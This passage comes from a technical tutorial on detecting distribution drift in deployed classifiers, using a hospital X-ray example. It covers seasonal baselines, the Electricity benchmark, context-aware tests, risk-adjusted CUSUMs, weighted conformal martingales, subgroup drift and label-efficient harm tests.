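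Suppose the score is 1 when the classifier reports pneumonia, which in the earlier example it did for 13.5% of images normally and 20.5% in winter. A single bound for the whole year would have to be 20.5%, so the detector couldn't reliably detect a summer rise from 13.5% to 20.5%. With a summer bound of 13.5% and the best bet for that change, $\lambda=0.6$, the detector needs about 370 images to detect the rise at a threshold of 1,000, which takes little more than a day.

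The guarantee holds only for winters that the hospital allowed for. If a severe flu season pushes the share to 28%, the same bet against a winter bound of 20.5% raises an alarm after about 470 images. The hospital could set the winter bound at 28%, but then an equally large rise caused by a fault would go undetected in any winter.

Correlation complicates the choice further, because during an outbreak the expected share for tomorrow is above the seasonal average. The hospital can raise the bound to cover outbreaks or let it follow a forecast, but the forecast then absorbs part of any real shift, as it does with residuals. The false-alarm guarantee holds for dependent data, but when Shin and colleagues analyse delay, they typically assume that observations after the change are independent of those before it. Saha and Ramdas develop a detector for one explicit form of dependence, where a stream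 switches between two states with fixed probabilities, to detect a change in those probabilities.

### Drift that returns on its own schedule

A calendar works well for a cycle of fixed length, but flu seasons start early in some years and late in others. If the yearly cycle above arrives four weeks late, the seasonal baseline is wrong by up to 0.24, nearly the whole allowance of 0.25. The error stays above 0.2 for about two months, and at errors of that size the chart's ARL is about 100 days instead of 740.

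The hospital could instead keep a separate reference for each past condition, such as a normal month, a flu outbreak and a heatwave, and raise an alarm only when new data match none of them. This avoids false alarms when a season comes late, but each added reference is another that a real fault could match. If an outbreak and a badly adjusted machine both make lungs look cloudier, a monitor that accepts outbreaks at any time would also accept the bad machine in July. The hospital could separate these two cases by tying the baseline to something it can observe, such as the number of positive flu tests. Time of day can also serve as a context variable.

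Whether a recurring change deserves an alarm also depends on how accurate the classifier is during that change. If it was never accurate during outbreaks, it will make the same errors each time an outbreak returns, and a seasonal baseline will suppress the warning that staff need. Before using a seasonal baseline, the hospital should check the classifier's accuracy in every season it plans to call normal.

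### How the Electricity dataset misled researchers

For years, researchers judged drift detectors by whether they improved an adaptive classifier on real data, and they often used the Electricity dataset. It has 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market between 1996 and 1998, and the task is to predict whether the price goes up or down. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, counted more than 40 experiments that had used it.

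Žliobaitė showed that simply predicting that the next label will repeat the last one, without a model, does well on this dataset. This rule is right 85% of the time because ups and downs come in long runs. The price goes down in 58% of the records, so if the labels were independent, the rule would be right $0.58^2+0.42^2=51\%$ of the time. These figures imply that neighbouring labels have a correlation of about 0.7 and that a run lasts about seven half-hours on average.

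This makes a useless detector look good. A detector could raise alarms at random, with the classifier discarding its past after each one and learning only from recent labels. The classifier would score 58% with no alarms, because it would always predict "down", and 85% with an alarm after every record, because it would repeat the last label. Between these extremes, more random alarms give higher accuracy. The resets help because they shorten the classifier's memory, and they would help even if the rule linking inputs to labels never changed.

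Žliobaitė collected 17 published results on this dataset, and 11 were below the 85.3% accuracy reached by repeating the last label. Ross and colleagues had reported that their detector significantly improved accuracy on the dataset, and one of their results is on the list at 88.0%, 2.7 points above the last-label rule. They acknowledged that their model ignored possible correlation and seasonal trends, and that they couldn't tell whether the detector had found abrupt changes or gradual drift that had accumulated. Žliobaitė recommended comparing every method with the last-label rule. Albert Bifet returned to the subject in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017).

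The hospital couldn't use this shortcut anyway, because its labels arrive weeks late. A detector known for good results on Electricity may therefore not help the hospital.

The dataset is still in use. *AIBL* (2026) tests a learning method on it and reveals each true label before the next prediction, so the last-label rule remains a relevant comparison. The paper notes that nobody has marked when drift occurs in the data, so it reports predictive performance and makes no claim about how fast the method recovers from a drift.

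A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured detectors' false alarms on a real stream with a known season. The recent measurements come from easier conditions. Singh's randomly drawn days had no seasons or correlation. Oda tried to tune several detectors until they gave no false alarms on stationary artificial streams. DDM and its variant EDDM gave false alarms at every setting. Page–Hinkley gave none only at a threshold where it missed every drift in SEA, a standard set of artificial streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of the drifts in SEA. Detectors that struggle this much on stationary data are unlikely to do better during a flu season.

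### Correlated scores from language-model systems

Services built on large language models produce strongly correlated data. Users choose their next prompt after reading the last response, and the documents the system retrieves or the tools it calls may depend on earlier steps. Exchangeability is therefore hard to justify. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes reducing each interaction (a prompt, a response and any feedback) to a score, such as whether the user had to correct the answer, and defining a change as a change in the distribution of the score given the past. The paper is an argument about method and contains no measurements.

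Ignoring the dependence could make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose a service gives 1,000 responses a day in 100 conversations of 10 responses each, and the operator tracks the share of refusals. If refusals within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the daily share is $1+9\times0.3=3.7$ times what it would be for independent responses. If the operator sets limits at three standard deviations assuming independence, they are actually at 1.56. About 12% of normal days then fall outside the limits, and the ARL drops from 370 days to about 8.

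The operator can avoid most of this by computing one score per conversation and estimating the variance from the differences between conversations. The scores may still be correlated if one user has several conversations or many users react to the same news event. The operator then needs larger units, such as all of one user's conversations in a week, which leaves fewer units and so delays an alarm.

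## Allowing for a changing population

Suppose the hospital runs its classifier at two sites. The classifier is wrong on 4% of X-rays at site A and on 10% at site B, where the machines are older. Site B takes 20% of the X-rays until a nearby clinic closes, and 40% afterwards. The overall error rate rises from $0.8\times4\%+0.2\times10\%=5.2\%$ to $0.6\times4\%+0.4\times10\%=6.4\%$, although nothing has changed within either site.

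Whether this deserves an alarm depends on what the hospital counts as a change. An engineer has no new reason to retrain the classifier, because it works as well as before on each site's images. A manager responsible for patients may still want to know, because the classifier now makes about 19 errors a day instead of 16, at 300 X-rays a day. The choice of monitoring method determines whether this counts as a change. The delays below are for CUSUMs designed for exactly this change, with a threshold of 6.9.

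| Signal | Alarm? |
|---|---|
| Overall error rate | Yes, after about 5,100 labelled predictions |
| Share of images from site B | Yes, after about 66 images |
| All images together, compared with reference data | Yes, if the two sites' images look different |
| Error rate at each site | No |
| Images from each site, compared with that site's reference data | No |

The hospital can split any change in the overall error rate into two parts. If site $s$ has a share $\pi_s$ of the images and an error rate $e_s$, and primes mark the values after the change, then

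$$\sum_s \pi'_s e'_s-\sum_s \pi_s e_s=\sum_s(\pi'_s-\pi_s)\,e_s+\sum_s\pi'_s\,(e'_s-e_s).$$

The first sum on the right is the effect of the changing mix, here 1.2 percentage points. The second is the effect of changes within the sites, here zero.

A *context variable* is a recorded quantity, such as the site, whose distribution may change without raising an alarm. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a skin-lesion classifier whose patients' ages vary through the day. Its developers trained it on all ages, so its operator wants alarms only for changes that the age mix can't explain. Choosing a context variable needs care, because the monitor ignores any change that the variable explains. If the operator chose image brightness, the monitor might never raise an alarm about a failing machine that darkened the images.

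### Context-aware drift detection

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, turn this idea into a statistical test. Let $S$ be what the monitor measures, such as an image's embedding, and let $C$ be the context. The null hypothesis is

$$P_{\text{ref}}(S\mid C=c)=P_{\text{new}}(S\mid C=c)$$

for every context $c$ that occurs in the recent data. The distribution of $C$ itself may change freely.

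The test uses a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) that compares only images with similar contexts. For a context $c$, it gives each reference image $s_i$ a weight $a_i$ and each recent image $s'_j$ a weight $b_j$, and computes

$$U(c)=\sum_{i,i'}a_ia_{i'}k(s_i,s_{i'})+\sum_{j,j'}b_jb_{j'}k(s'_j,s'_{j'})-2\sum_{i,j}a_ib_jk(s_i,s'_j),$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two images, as in the ordinary MMD. The reference weights are the entries of $(L+\lambda nI)^{-1}\ell(c)$. Here $L$ holds the similarities between the contexts of the $n$ reference images, $\ell(c)$ holds the similarity of each to $c$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The recent weights come from the same formula applied to the recent images.

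The test sets aside a quarter of the recent images and averages $U(c)$ over their contexts to get the final statistic. If the similarity between two contexts is 1 for the same site and 0 for different sites, all images from one site get nearly equal weights. The statistic is then about $0.6\,U(A)+0.4\,U(B)$, where $U(A)$ and $U(B)$ are each almost an ordinary MMD between that site's old and new images.

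An ordinary permutation test computes the p-value by shuffling the labels "reference" and "recent" at random, so the simulated recent batches would not keep the real batch's mix of sites. Cobb and Van Looveren instead fit a classifier that estimates $e(c)$, the chance that an image with context $c$ is recent, and label each image "recent" with that probability. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 reference images, 200 of them from site B, and 1,000 recent images, 400 of them from site B. Then $e(A)=600/1{,}400=43\%$ and $e(B)=400/600=67\%$, so a simulated recent batch has about 600 images from A and 400 from B, like the real one. The p-value is the share of simulated batches whose statistic is larger than the real batch's.

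Every context in the recent data must also have a chance of appearing in the reference data. The reverse isn't necessary, so a batch of night-time images can lack daytime contexts. If the hospital opens a site C, then $e(C)=1$, and every simulated recent batch includes all of site C's images. The test then has no reference images from site C for comparison, so it can't show whether the new ones are normal.

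In the simplest experiment, the measurement followed a normal distribution centred on the context, and the recent contexts had half the spread of the reference contexts. This was a permitted change, so the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 100 runs, the ordinary MMD test's p-values had a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.96 from an even spread, which means the test gave a false alarm at the 5% level in at least 96 runs. The context-aware test's p-values had a distance of 0.09, within the range expected by chance.

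Cobb and Van Looveren also compared their test with a simpler method, which picks reference data with matching contexts and then applies the ordinary MMD. They measured power by the chance that a batch with a real change gets a lower p-value than a batch without one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The recent contexts fell into two clusters, and the measurement shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation in one of them. With 1,024 samples, the context-aware test scored 80% and the simpler method 68%. With 128 samples, both did little better than guessing, at 56% and 53%.

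A third experiment used ImageNet photographs in six broad classes, with the classifier's own predictions as the context. When the recent batch contained only images that the classifier assigned to one class, the context-aware test stayed calibrated, while the simpler remedy had a distance of 0.89. When the contents of one class changed, the context-aware test scored 82% with 512 images and the ordinary MMD scored 58%. The advantage disappeared when all six classes changed.

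The method tests one batch and returns a p-value, so it isn't a sequential detector. The hospital could apply it to each day's images, but the number of simulated batches limits the average run length (ARL). With 100 simulated batches, as in the experiments, even the strictest rule, which raises an alarm only when the real statistic exceeds every simulated one, would give a false alarm about every 101 days. The test also assumes that images are independent once their contexts are known, but images from the same flu outbreak are not independent.

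### Risk-adjusted CUSUM

Surgery has the same problem, since a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will lose more of them than a colleague of equal skill. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, addressed it with a CUSUM that compares each outcome with the risk predicted for that patient. Let $p_t$ be the predicted probability of a bad outcome, and let $y_t$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. To detect a multiplication of the odds by $\delta$, the chart adds

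$$W_t=\log\frac{\delta^{\,y_t}}{1-p_t+\delta p_t}$$

after each patient and resets at zero as usual. With $\delta=2$, a death adds 0.67 if the predicted risk was 2%, but only 0.36 if it was 40%. A survival subtracts 0.02 in the first case and 0.34 in the second.

The predicted risks usually come from a logistic regression on patients' characteristics, as *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes. The outcome is whether the patient had an adverse event within a fixed number of days, so each patient's result can be added to the chart only after that many days. *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts* (Gombay, Hussein and Steiner, 2011) reports that the chart was first applied to deaths within 30 days of heart surgery and that it shares the CUSUM's optimality properties.

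The hospital can use the same chart for classification errors, with a predicted risk of 4% at site A and 10% at site B. If nothing changes within the sites, the average increment is −0.011 at A and −0.026 at B, so the total tends to fall whatever the mix of images from the two sites. The likelihood ratio for each image still has an expected value of 1, so a threshold of 6.9 guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 labelled predictions however quickly site B grows.

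After site B's share reaches 40%, the actual ARL is much longer, about 70,000 labelled predictions. A chart that used a single risk of 5.2% for every image would have an ARL of roughly 80,000 at the old mix and about 5,000 at the new one. At 300 labelled predictions a day, the clinic's closure would reduce the average time between that chart's false alarms from about nine months to less than three weeks.

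This protection depends on accurate predicted risks. Suppose the true error rate at B has always been 15%, but the hospital has estimated it at 10%. The adjusted chart still tends to fall while B takes 20% of the images, but it climbs on average once B takes more than 57%. A change in the population can thus make the chart climb because of an old mistake in the risk model, and staff may read the climb as a new fault in the classifier.

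### The calibration CUSUM

A classifier already supplies a predicted probability for each image, so the hospital can test the outcomes against those probabilities directly. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* extends Steiner and colleagues' chart in this way. It compares the hypothesis that each probability $p$ is right with the hypothesis that the true probability is

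$$g(p)=\frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma+(1-p)^\gamma}.$$

The parameter $\delta$ multiplies the odds, as before, and $\gamma$ raises them to a power. With $\delta=1$ and $\gamma=1/2$, a prediction of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). A $\gamma$ below 1 therefore describes an overconfident classifier.

With a fixed limit, the false-alarm rate would vary with the mix of predictions. The chart therefore recalculates its limit at every step, so the limit adjusts if the hospital begins to receive sicker patients. It simulates thousands of copies of itself with outcomes drawn from the current predicted probabilities, sets the limit so that a share $\alpha$ of the copies exceed it, and carries only the rest forward to the next step. Cobb and colleagues set thresholds for sliding windows in a similar way, but they use reference data instead of predictions.

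With $\alpha=0.005$, which should give an ARL of 200 steps, simulated charts ran for an average of 205 to 234 steps before a false alarm. When the simulation doubled the true odds, the average delay was 37 steps with one outcome per step and 20 steps with three.

The paper then applies the chart to a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in small photographs. The network's raw confidence scores were so poorly calibrated that the chart climbed from the start. In one version of the experiment, the fitted correction turned a score of 99% into a probability of about 66%. In the drift test, the images used for training and recalibration included no birds or aeroplanes. Neither did the first 3,500 monitored images, and the chart raised no alarm on them. After that, half the images showed birds or aeroplanes, and the chart raised an alarm at the 33rd image after this change.

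That detection is fast, but it comes from one stream with a large, sudden change, and the chart needs the true label of every image. Charts designed to detect higher odds or overconfidence detected the new images, but charts designed to detect the opposite changes did not.

The chart can tolerate a changing mix only if the classifier is calibrated at each site. Suppose the classifier reported 94.8% confidence in every prediction at both sites. At the old mix its accuracy was also 94.8%, so it would be calibrated on average. At the new mix its accuracy is 93.6%, so it would be overconfident on average, although nothing has changed within either site. A classifier that reported 96% at A and 90% at B would stay calibrated at any mix.

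### Weighted conformal martingales

A conformal test martingale, described earlier, treats any departure from exchangeability as evidence, including a harmless change in the patient mix. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, correct for the mix by giving the reference examples unequal weights. Each example gets a score $v_i$ for how badly the classifier did on it, such as 1 minus the probability of the true class. The p-value of a new example is

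$$p_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\Bigl[\mathbf 1\{v_i>v_n\}+U_n\,\mathbf 1\{v_i=v_n\}\Bigr],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, $U_n$ is a random number that breaks ties, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to how much more common that kind of input has become.

In the two-site example, images from B get a weight of $0.4/0.2=2$ and images from A get $0.6/0.8=0.75$. The misclassified images have the highest scores and make up 5.2% of the reference data. With the new mix, 6.4% of new images have scores in that range, so small p-values become too common and an unweighted martingale would tend to grow. After weighting, the misclassified images make up $0.75\times3.2\%+2\times2\%=6.4\%$ of the weighted reference data, which matches their share among the new images.

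For X-rays there is no simple list of shares, so the method has to estimate the weights. WATCH runs two martingales, one that uses only the inputs and a main one that uses labels. When the first grows past a set level, WATCH starts training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, and the classifier's output supplies the weights for the main martingale. The main martingale tests the null hypothesis that $P(Y\mid X)$ hasn't changed and that the estimated weights are right. An alarm can therefore mean concept drift, or input drift that the weights don't capture, for example because the new patients are unlike any in the reference data.

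The two martingales together suggest a cause:

| Inputs-only martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis in WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | No alarm | Mild input drift |
| Grows | Alarm | Severe input drift |
| Stays low | Alarm | Concept drift |

This can give the wrong diagnosis when both kinds of drift occur together, as they plausibly did when COVID-19 arrived. Both martingales would grow, and someone using the table would attribute the whole problem to the inputs.

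Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a US survey of medical spending, with a shift in the inputs after the first 500 of 3,000 test examples. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. A standard martingale raised an alarm even though its intervals had become more reliable. The weighted martingale adapted and raised no alarm. On small photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm when fewer than half the images were slightly brightened, but it did when 70% were severely altered. These photograph results are averages of only five runs.

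They also measured how quickly the method detected concept drift, using 200 runs on each of three datasets. On the medical data, the weighted martingale took 116 examples and the unweighted one 115, so the ability to adapt barely slowed detection. A rival test of average loss took 537 examples with the same 1% limit on the chance of any false alarm. With a guaranteed ARL of 20,000 instead, the gap was much smaller, at 102 examples against 111. On a bicycle-hire dataset, the two methods detected drift equally quickly.

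The false-alarm guarantees hold only if the weights are correct, and Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of approximate weights to future work. A more basic limitation is that a "mild" shift, meaning one the method can adapt to, can still raise the error rate. If site B took all the X-rays, the overall error rate would be 10%. With correct weights, the martingale would still not be expected to grow, because the classifier would be just as accurate on site B's images as before.

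### When a steady average hides a failing group

The opposite mistake is to trust an overall error rate because it hasn't moved. Suppose site B keeps its 20% share, the error rate at A improves from 4% to 3%, and the rate at B worsens from 10% to 14%. The overall rate is still $0.8\times3\%+0.2\times14\%=5.2\%$, so a chart of that rate would show no change. The overall rate would also be 5.2% if both sites got worse, with rates of 5% at A and 12% at B, while B's share fell to 3%.

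The hospital can chart each site separately, but the failing group may be a combination that nobody thought to list, such as women over 80 X-rayed on a portable machine. Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, automate the search. Their method, DriftInspector, lists every combination of recorded attributes that covers at least 1% of the training data. For each group, it compares the accuracy in a recent window with the accuracy in a reference window:

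$$t=\frac{|\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{new}}|}{\sqrt{V_{\text{ref}}+V_{\text{new}}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated accuracy and $V$ the variance of that estimate. It raises an alarm if $t$ exceeds 5 in any group.

A set of census records with 14 attributes produced 192,099 groups. If the hospital tested that many groups at the 5% level, it should expect about 9,600 false flags each time. A Bonferroni correction would require $t$ to exceed about 5.15, so the fixed threshold of 5 is nearly as strict. With normally distributed errors, the fixed threshold would limit the chance of any false alarm in one comparison to about 11%. The measured rate was only 1.6%, probably because the groups overlap so much that their results rise and fall together.

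The strict threshold makes small groups hard to monitor. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the hospital's patients, or three a day, and its error rate rises from 10% to 30%. For an even chance of $t$ exceeding 5, each window needs about 188 of these patients, which takes two months. If the hospital had named that group in advance and tested it alone at the 5% level, it would need only 29 patients, which takes ten days. With a list of ten groups and a Bonferroni correction, it would need about 59. There is a good case for choosing a short list of groups where a failure would matter most and using the full search as a slower supplement.

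Monitoring many groups similarly slows a sequential detector. An e-detector for this group alone, with a threshold of 1,000 and the bet best suited to the change, needs about 45 patients to detect it. If the hospital averages e-detectors over all 192,099 groups, the delay rises to about 124 patients.

Giobergia and colleagues tested their method, DriftInspector, by picking a group at random and gradually flipping its labels in census records. DriftInspector missed 15% of these changes, while the Drift Detection Method, which tracks overall performance, missed 25%. When they blurred the images of one group in a set of face photographs, DriftInspector missed 2% and the Drift Detection Method missed 12%. The advantage came from small groups, and nearly all the detectors found the change once the affected group made up 10% of the data.

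The alarm doesn't necessarily identify the right group. In one example with the photographs, the blurred group ranked 17th, and many of the groups above it were narrower versions of it. Staff would have to read the top of the list as a description of one problem. The method also needs labels, and it can't find a group defined by something nobody recorded.

### Populations that respond to the classifier

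All of these methods assume that the population changes independently of the classifier, but the classifier can also cause the change. Suppose the hospital uses a second model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model accurately predicts a 40% risk for some patients. Doctors start treating these patients early, which halves their risk to 20%. The predictions are now too high because doctors acted on them, and a risk-adjusted CUSUM designed to detect a halving of the odds would raise an alarm after about 82 of these patients.

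The hospital can't solve this by making early treatment a context variable if its reference data come from before doctors used the model. Nobody in those data received early treatment because of a prediction, so the overlap requirement fails. The hospital could collect new reference data after the doctors' habits have settled, then monitor for further changes.

Fraudsters deliberately adapt to a classifier, and their behavior may never stabilize. In Szandala and Raczkowski's experiment with Bitcoin transactions, illicit transactions came to resemble licit ones, though on a schedule the researchers chose. Such imitation changes $P(Y\mid X)$ as well as $P(X)$, because an ordinary-looking transaction becomes more likely to be fraudulent.

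Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a week, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its classifier blocks 800 of the fraudulent payments and about 500 honest ones. Fraudsters then learn to imitate honest customers, and the classifier blocks only 300 of their payments, so the total blocked falls from 1,300 to 800. The total would also have fallen to 800 if fraud had dropped to 375 payments a week and the classifier still caught 80% of them. If the bank allows the amount of fraud to vary without an alarm, it would raise no alarm in either case from this total alone. It can tell the two cases apart later from customers' reports of fraud, because the classifier misses 700 fraudulent payments a week in the first case and 75 in the second.

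A population that keeps responding can also violate the assumptions behind the statistical guarantees. The general theorem behind WATCH allows new data to depend on which cases have already occurred, but not on their order. Fraudsters who react mainly to last week's refusals violate this condition, which Prinster and colleagues added in a 2026 revision after finding a three-observation counterexample to the original theorem. The version of WATCH used in the experiments makes the stronger assumption that observations after the shift are independent draws from one new distribution. An e-detector's guarantee holds under any response that keeps the expected score, given everything observed so far, below the stated bound.

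## Checking for harm when labels are few or late

Many of the changes a drift detector finds are harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows this by simulating label shift with two normally distributed classes. When the class means are four standard deviations apart and one class shrinks from 70% of the data to 30%, the original classifier's error rate rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%. When the means are two standard deviations apart, increasing one class's share from 25% to 75% raises the error rate from 12.7% to 26%, while reducing it from 25% to 10% lowers the error rate to 8.7%. A label-shift detector could raise an alarm in all three cases, but only the second needs urgent action.

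A *harm test* asks whether the loss has risen above its reference level by more than a tolerance. The loss $\ell$ is a number between 0 and 1 for each prediction, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the *risk*, written $R_S$ for the reference data and $R_T$ for the data in service. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the null hypothesis is

$$R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon.$$

The hospital has to choose both the loss and the tolerance. For example, if it considers a missed pneumonia ten times as bad as a false positive, it could assign them losses of 1 and 0.1.

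Evidence of drift is a poor substitute for this test. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal test martingales, which measure evidence against exchangeability, on two slow drifts. One drift barely affected the classifier and the other seriously harmed it, but the martingales behaved similarly on both, even though their scores used the true labels.

### Comparing two confidence bounds

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test compares two bounds. The first, $U_S$, is an upper confidence bound on the reference risk, which the hospital computes once from labelled reference images. It is below the true risk with probability at most $\delta_S$. The second, $L_t$, is a lower bound on the *running risk*, the average expected loss over the first $t$ labelled images in service. The hospital raises an alarm when

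$$L_t>U_S+\varepsilon.$$

The lower bound has to be *time-uniform*, meaning the chance that it ever exceeds the running risk is at most $\delta_T$. An ordinary confidence bound holds at one time chosen in advance and would eventually fail if the hospital checked it every day. A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$.

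One simple time-uniform bound appears in the analysis of detection delay by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*:

$$L_t=\bar\ell_t-\frac1t\left[\frac{\ln(1/\delta_T)}{\lambda}+\frac{-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda}{\lambda}\,V_t\right],\qquad V_t=\sum_{i=1}^t(\ell_i-\bar\ell_{i-1})^2.$$

Here $\bar\ell_t$ is the average loss so far, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the hospital fixes in advance. The margin is smaller when the losses vary less. The bound comes from the same argument as the gambler's fair game, and it allows the risk to change over time.

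Suppose the classifier was wrong on 100 of 2,000 reference images, or 5%. With $\delta_S=0.025$, an exact binomial bound gives $U_S=6.05\%$. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the hospital raises an alarm when $L_t$ exceeds 8.05%. Now suppose the error rate is 12% from the first day of monitoring, with $\delta_T=0.025$ and $\lambda=0.25$. After 400 labels and 48 errors, the margin is about 5.3 points and $L_t$ is 6.7%, so there is no alarm. After 700 labels and 84 errors, the margin is 3.7 points and $L_t$ is 8.3%, so the hospital raises an alarm.

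The uncertainty about the reference risk acts as extra tolerance. If the true reference risk is 5%, an error rate of 8% is harmful by the hospital's definition, but this test will probably never detect it because it is below the alarm level of 8.05%. The CUSUM described earlier could detect the same rise with about 855 labels because it took the 5% as known. With Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the low variance of rare errors, $U_S$ would be 8.0% and the alarm level 10.0%. More labelled reference images would reduce the extra tolerance.

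Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested whether its error rate rose by more than ten percentage points on altered ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently raise the error rate that much. Moving them within the frame did, although a person would find those digits the easiest to read. The result was the same for five retrained networks. A second experiment used photographs with added fog. The loss was 1 when a prediction set left out the true class, and the tolerance was five percentage points. Of three levels of fog, only the heaviest consistently raised an alarm.

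### How a running average hides a late change

In the worked example, the harm began on the first day. If the classifier first works well for a long time, its good record dilutes the later errors. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 10,000 labelled images and then jumps to 12%. After $m$ more images, the running risk is

$$\frac{10{,}000\times5\%+m\times12\%}{10{,}000+m},$$

which passes 8.05% only when $m$ reaches about 7,700. At 300 labels a day, that takes 26 days, and the alarm comes later still because the lower bound is below the running risk.

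To fix this, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest Lorden's construction, described earlier, which starts a new copy of the test at every observation. The copy that starts at the change has no earlier good results to dilute the errors. The construction guarantees an average run length (ARL) of at least $1/\delta$, so $\delta$ has to be much smaller than before. With $\delta_T=0.00001$, the hospital would get an ARL of at least 100,000 images, provided the reference bound is right. Using the bound above, the test would then detect the jump to 12% after about 1,950 labels, however long the classifier had worked well.

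The hospital could also apply the e-detector described earlier to the errors, with 8.05% as the highest average error rate that counts as normal. With the same ARL and the bet best suited to a rise to 12%, the e-detector needs about 1,240 labels to detect that rise.

Restarting the test also changes which events count as harm. A restarted test uses only the images since the restart, so two bad weeks can cause an alarm even if the average for the year is acceptable. A hospital probably wants this, but it should choose its tolerance with short bad periods in mind.

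### Predicting errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels in service with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. They argue that this can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of case on which the first does badly. The method works as follows:

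1. Train the error estimator $\hat r(x)$ on labelled data that the classifier was not trained on.
2. On other labelled reference data, choose a cutoff $\hat q$ and flag every case with $\hat r(x)>\hat q$. The cutoff should flag as many of the real errors as possible while keeping the share of flags that are false below a limit, which was 20% in the experiments.
3. In service, record the share of cases flagged so far, $F_t$, and compute

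$$L_t=F_t-\hat A_0-w_t-w_n.$$

Here $\hat A_0$ is the share of all reference cases that were flagged but correctly classified, and $w_t$ and $w_n$ are margins for uncertainty. The hospital raises an alarm when $L_t$ exceeds the upper bound on the reference error rate plus the tolerance. For losses with more than two values, the method also chooses a cutoff above which a loss counts as a high error.

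Suppose that, of all reference images, the estimator flags 4% that the classifier gets wrong and 1% that it gets right, for a total of 5%. If the share of flagged images rises to 14% in service, subtracting the usual 1% of false flags gives an estimated error rate of at least 13%, before the margins.

This subtraction is valid only if false flags have not become more common. Under this assumption, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the bounds' error probabilities, but harm can still go undetected.

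Amoukou and colleagues recommend a second version with more power. It compares flagged errors in service with flagged errors in the reference data, instead of with all reference errors. In the example, this lowers the baseline from 5% to 4%. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because flagged errors can become more common while the total error rate stays the same. This happens if the drift makes the classifier's existing errors easier to recognise.

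They tested this version on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The estimators were not very accurate, explaining at most about a quarter of the variance in the errors. However, a shift counted as harmful for a method if the same detector would have raised an alarm with the true errors, so the number of harmful shifts differed between methods, with 1,218 for averaging and 2,971 for the new method.

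### When the error estimator fails too

An estimator trained before the drift may fail under the same drift. Suppose a worn panel blurs the X-rays, and both the classifier and the estimator treat the blurred lungs as healthy. The classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 12%, but the estimator still flags 5% of images, so the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor can also raise a false alarm. For example, images from a new geriatric ward may differ so much from the estimator's training images that it flags more of them, even though the classifier's error rate hasn't risen.

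The artificial shifts were an easy test of this weakness. Amoukou and colleagues describe removing most of one group from the classifier's training data and later reintroducing it, but they do not describe removing it from the estimator's data. The estimator had presumably seen labelled examples of the failures it had to detect. In a harder test with US census records, they trained a classifier and an error estimator on one state's 2014 data, applied both to other states and years, and repeated this for each state. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, though just 1.9% of its alarms were false. Detection may have dropped partly because natural shifts tend to be smaller.

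They also found that the assumption about false flags held in only about half of the shifts. Where it failed, the share of false flags often rose by less than one percentage point. They call this rise small compared with their 20% limit on false flags. The tolerance is a better comparison, because the rise is a share of all cases and the 20% limit is a share of flagged cases. A one-point rise would use up half of the hospital's two-point tolerance, and the experiments used a tolerance of zero.

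The classifier's own confidence has the same weakness. A common method estimates the error rate from average confidence, so an average of 95% gives an estimated error rate of 5%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) explains that this works only while the confidence is calibrated, and that concept drift typically makes the estimate too low. Solozobov also added artificial drift to a fraud dataset of about 590,000 transactions. A combination of label-free signals detected input drift and mixed drift in every monitoring window, but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged, as the impossibility argument predicts.

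A few labels can expose a failing estimator. In the example of the worn panel, errors normally make up about 1% of the images that the estimator doesn't flag, but about 8% after the panel wears out. A radiologist who then checks 100 of these images at random should find about eight errors instead of one.

### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

*Prediction-powered risk monitoring*, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, builds this kind of check into the estimate. A second model labels every image, and true labels for a small sample correct its mistakes. With $n$ truly labelled images $(x_i,y_i)$ and $N$ others $\tilde x_j$, the estimated risk at each step is

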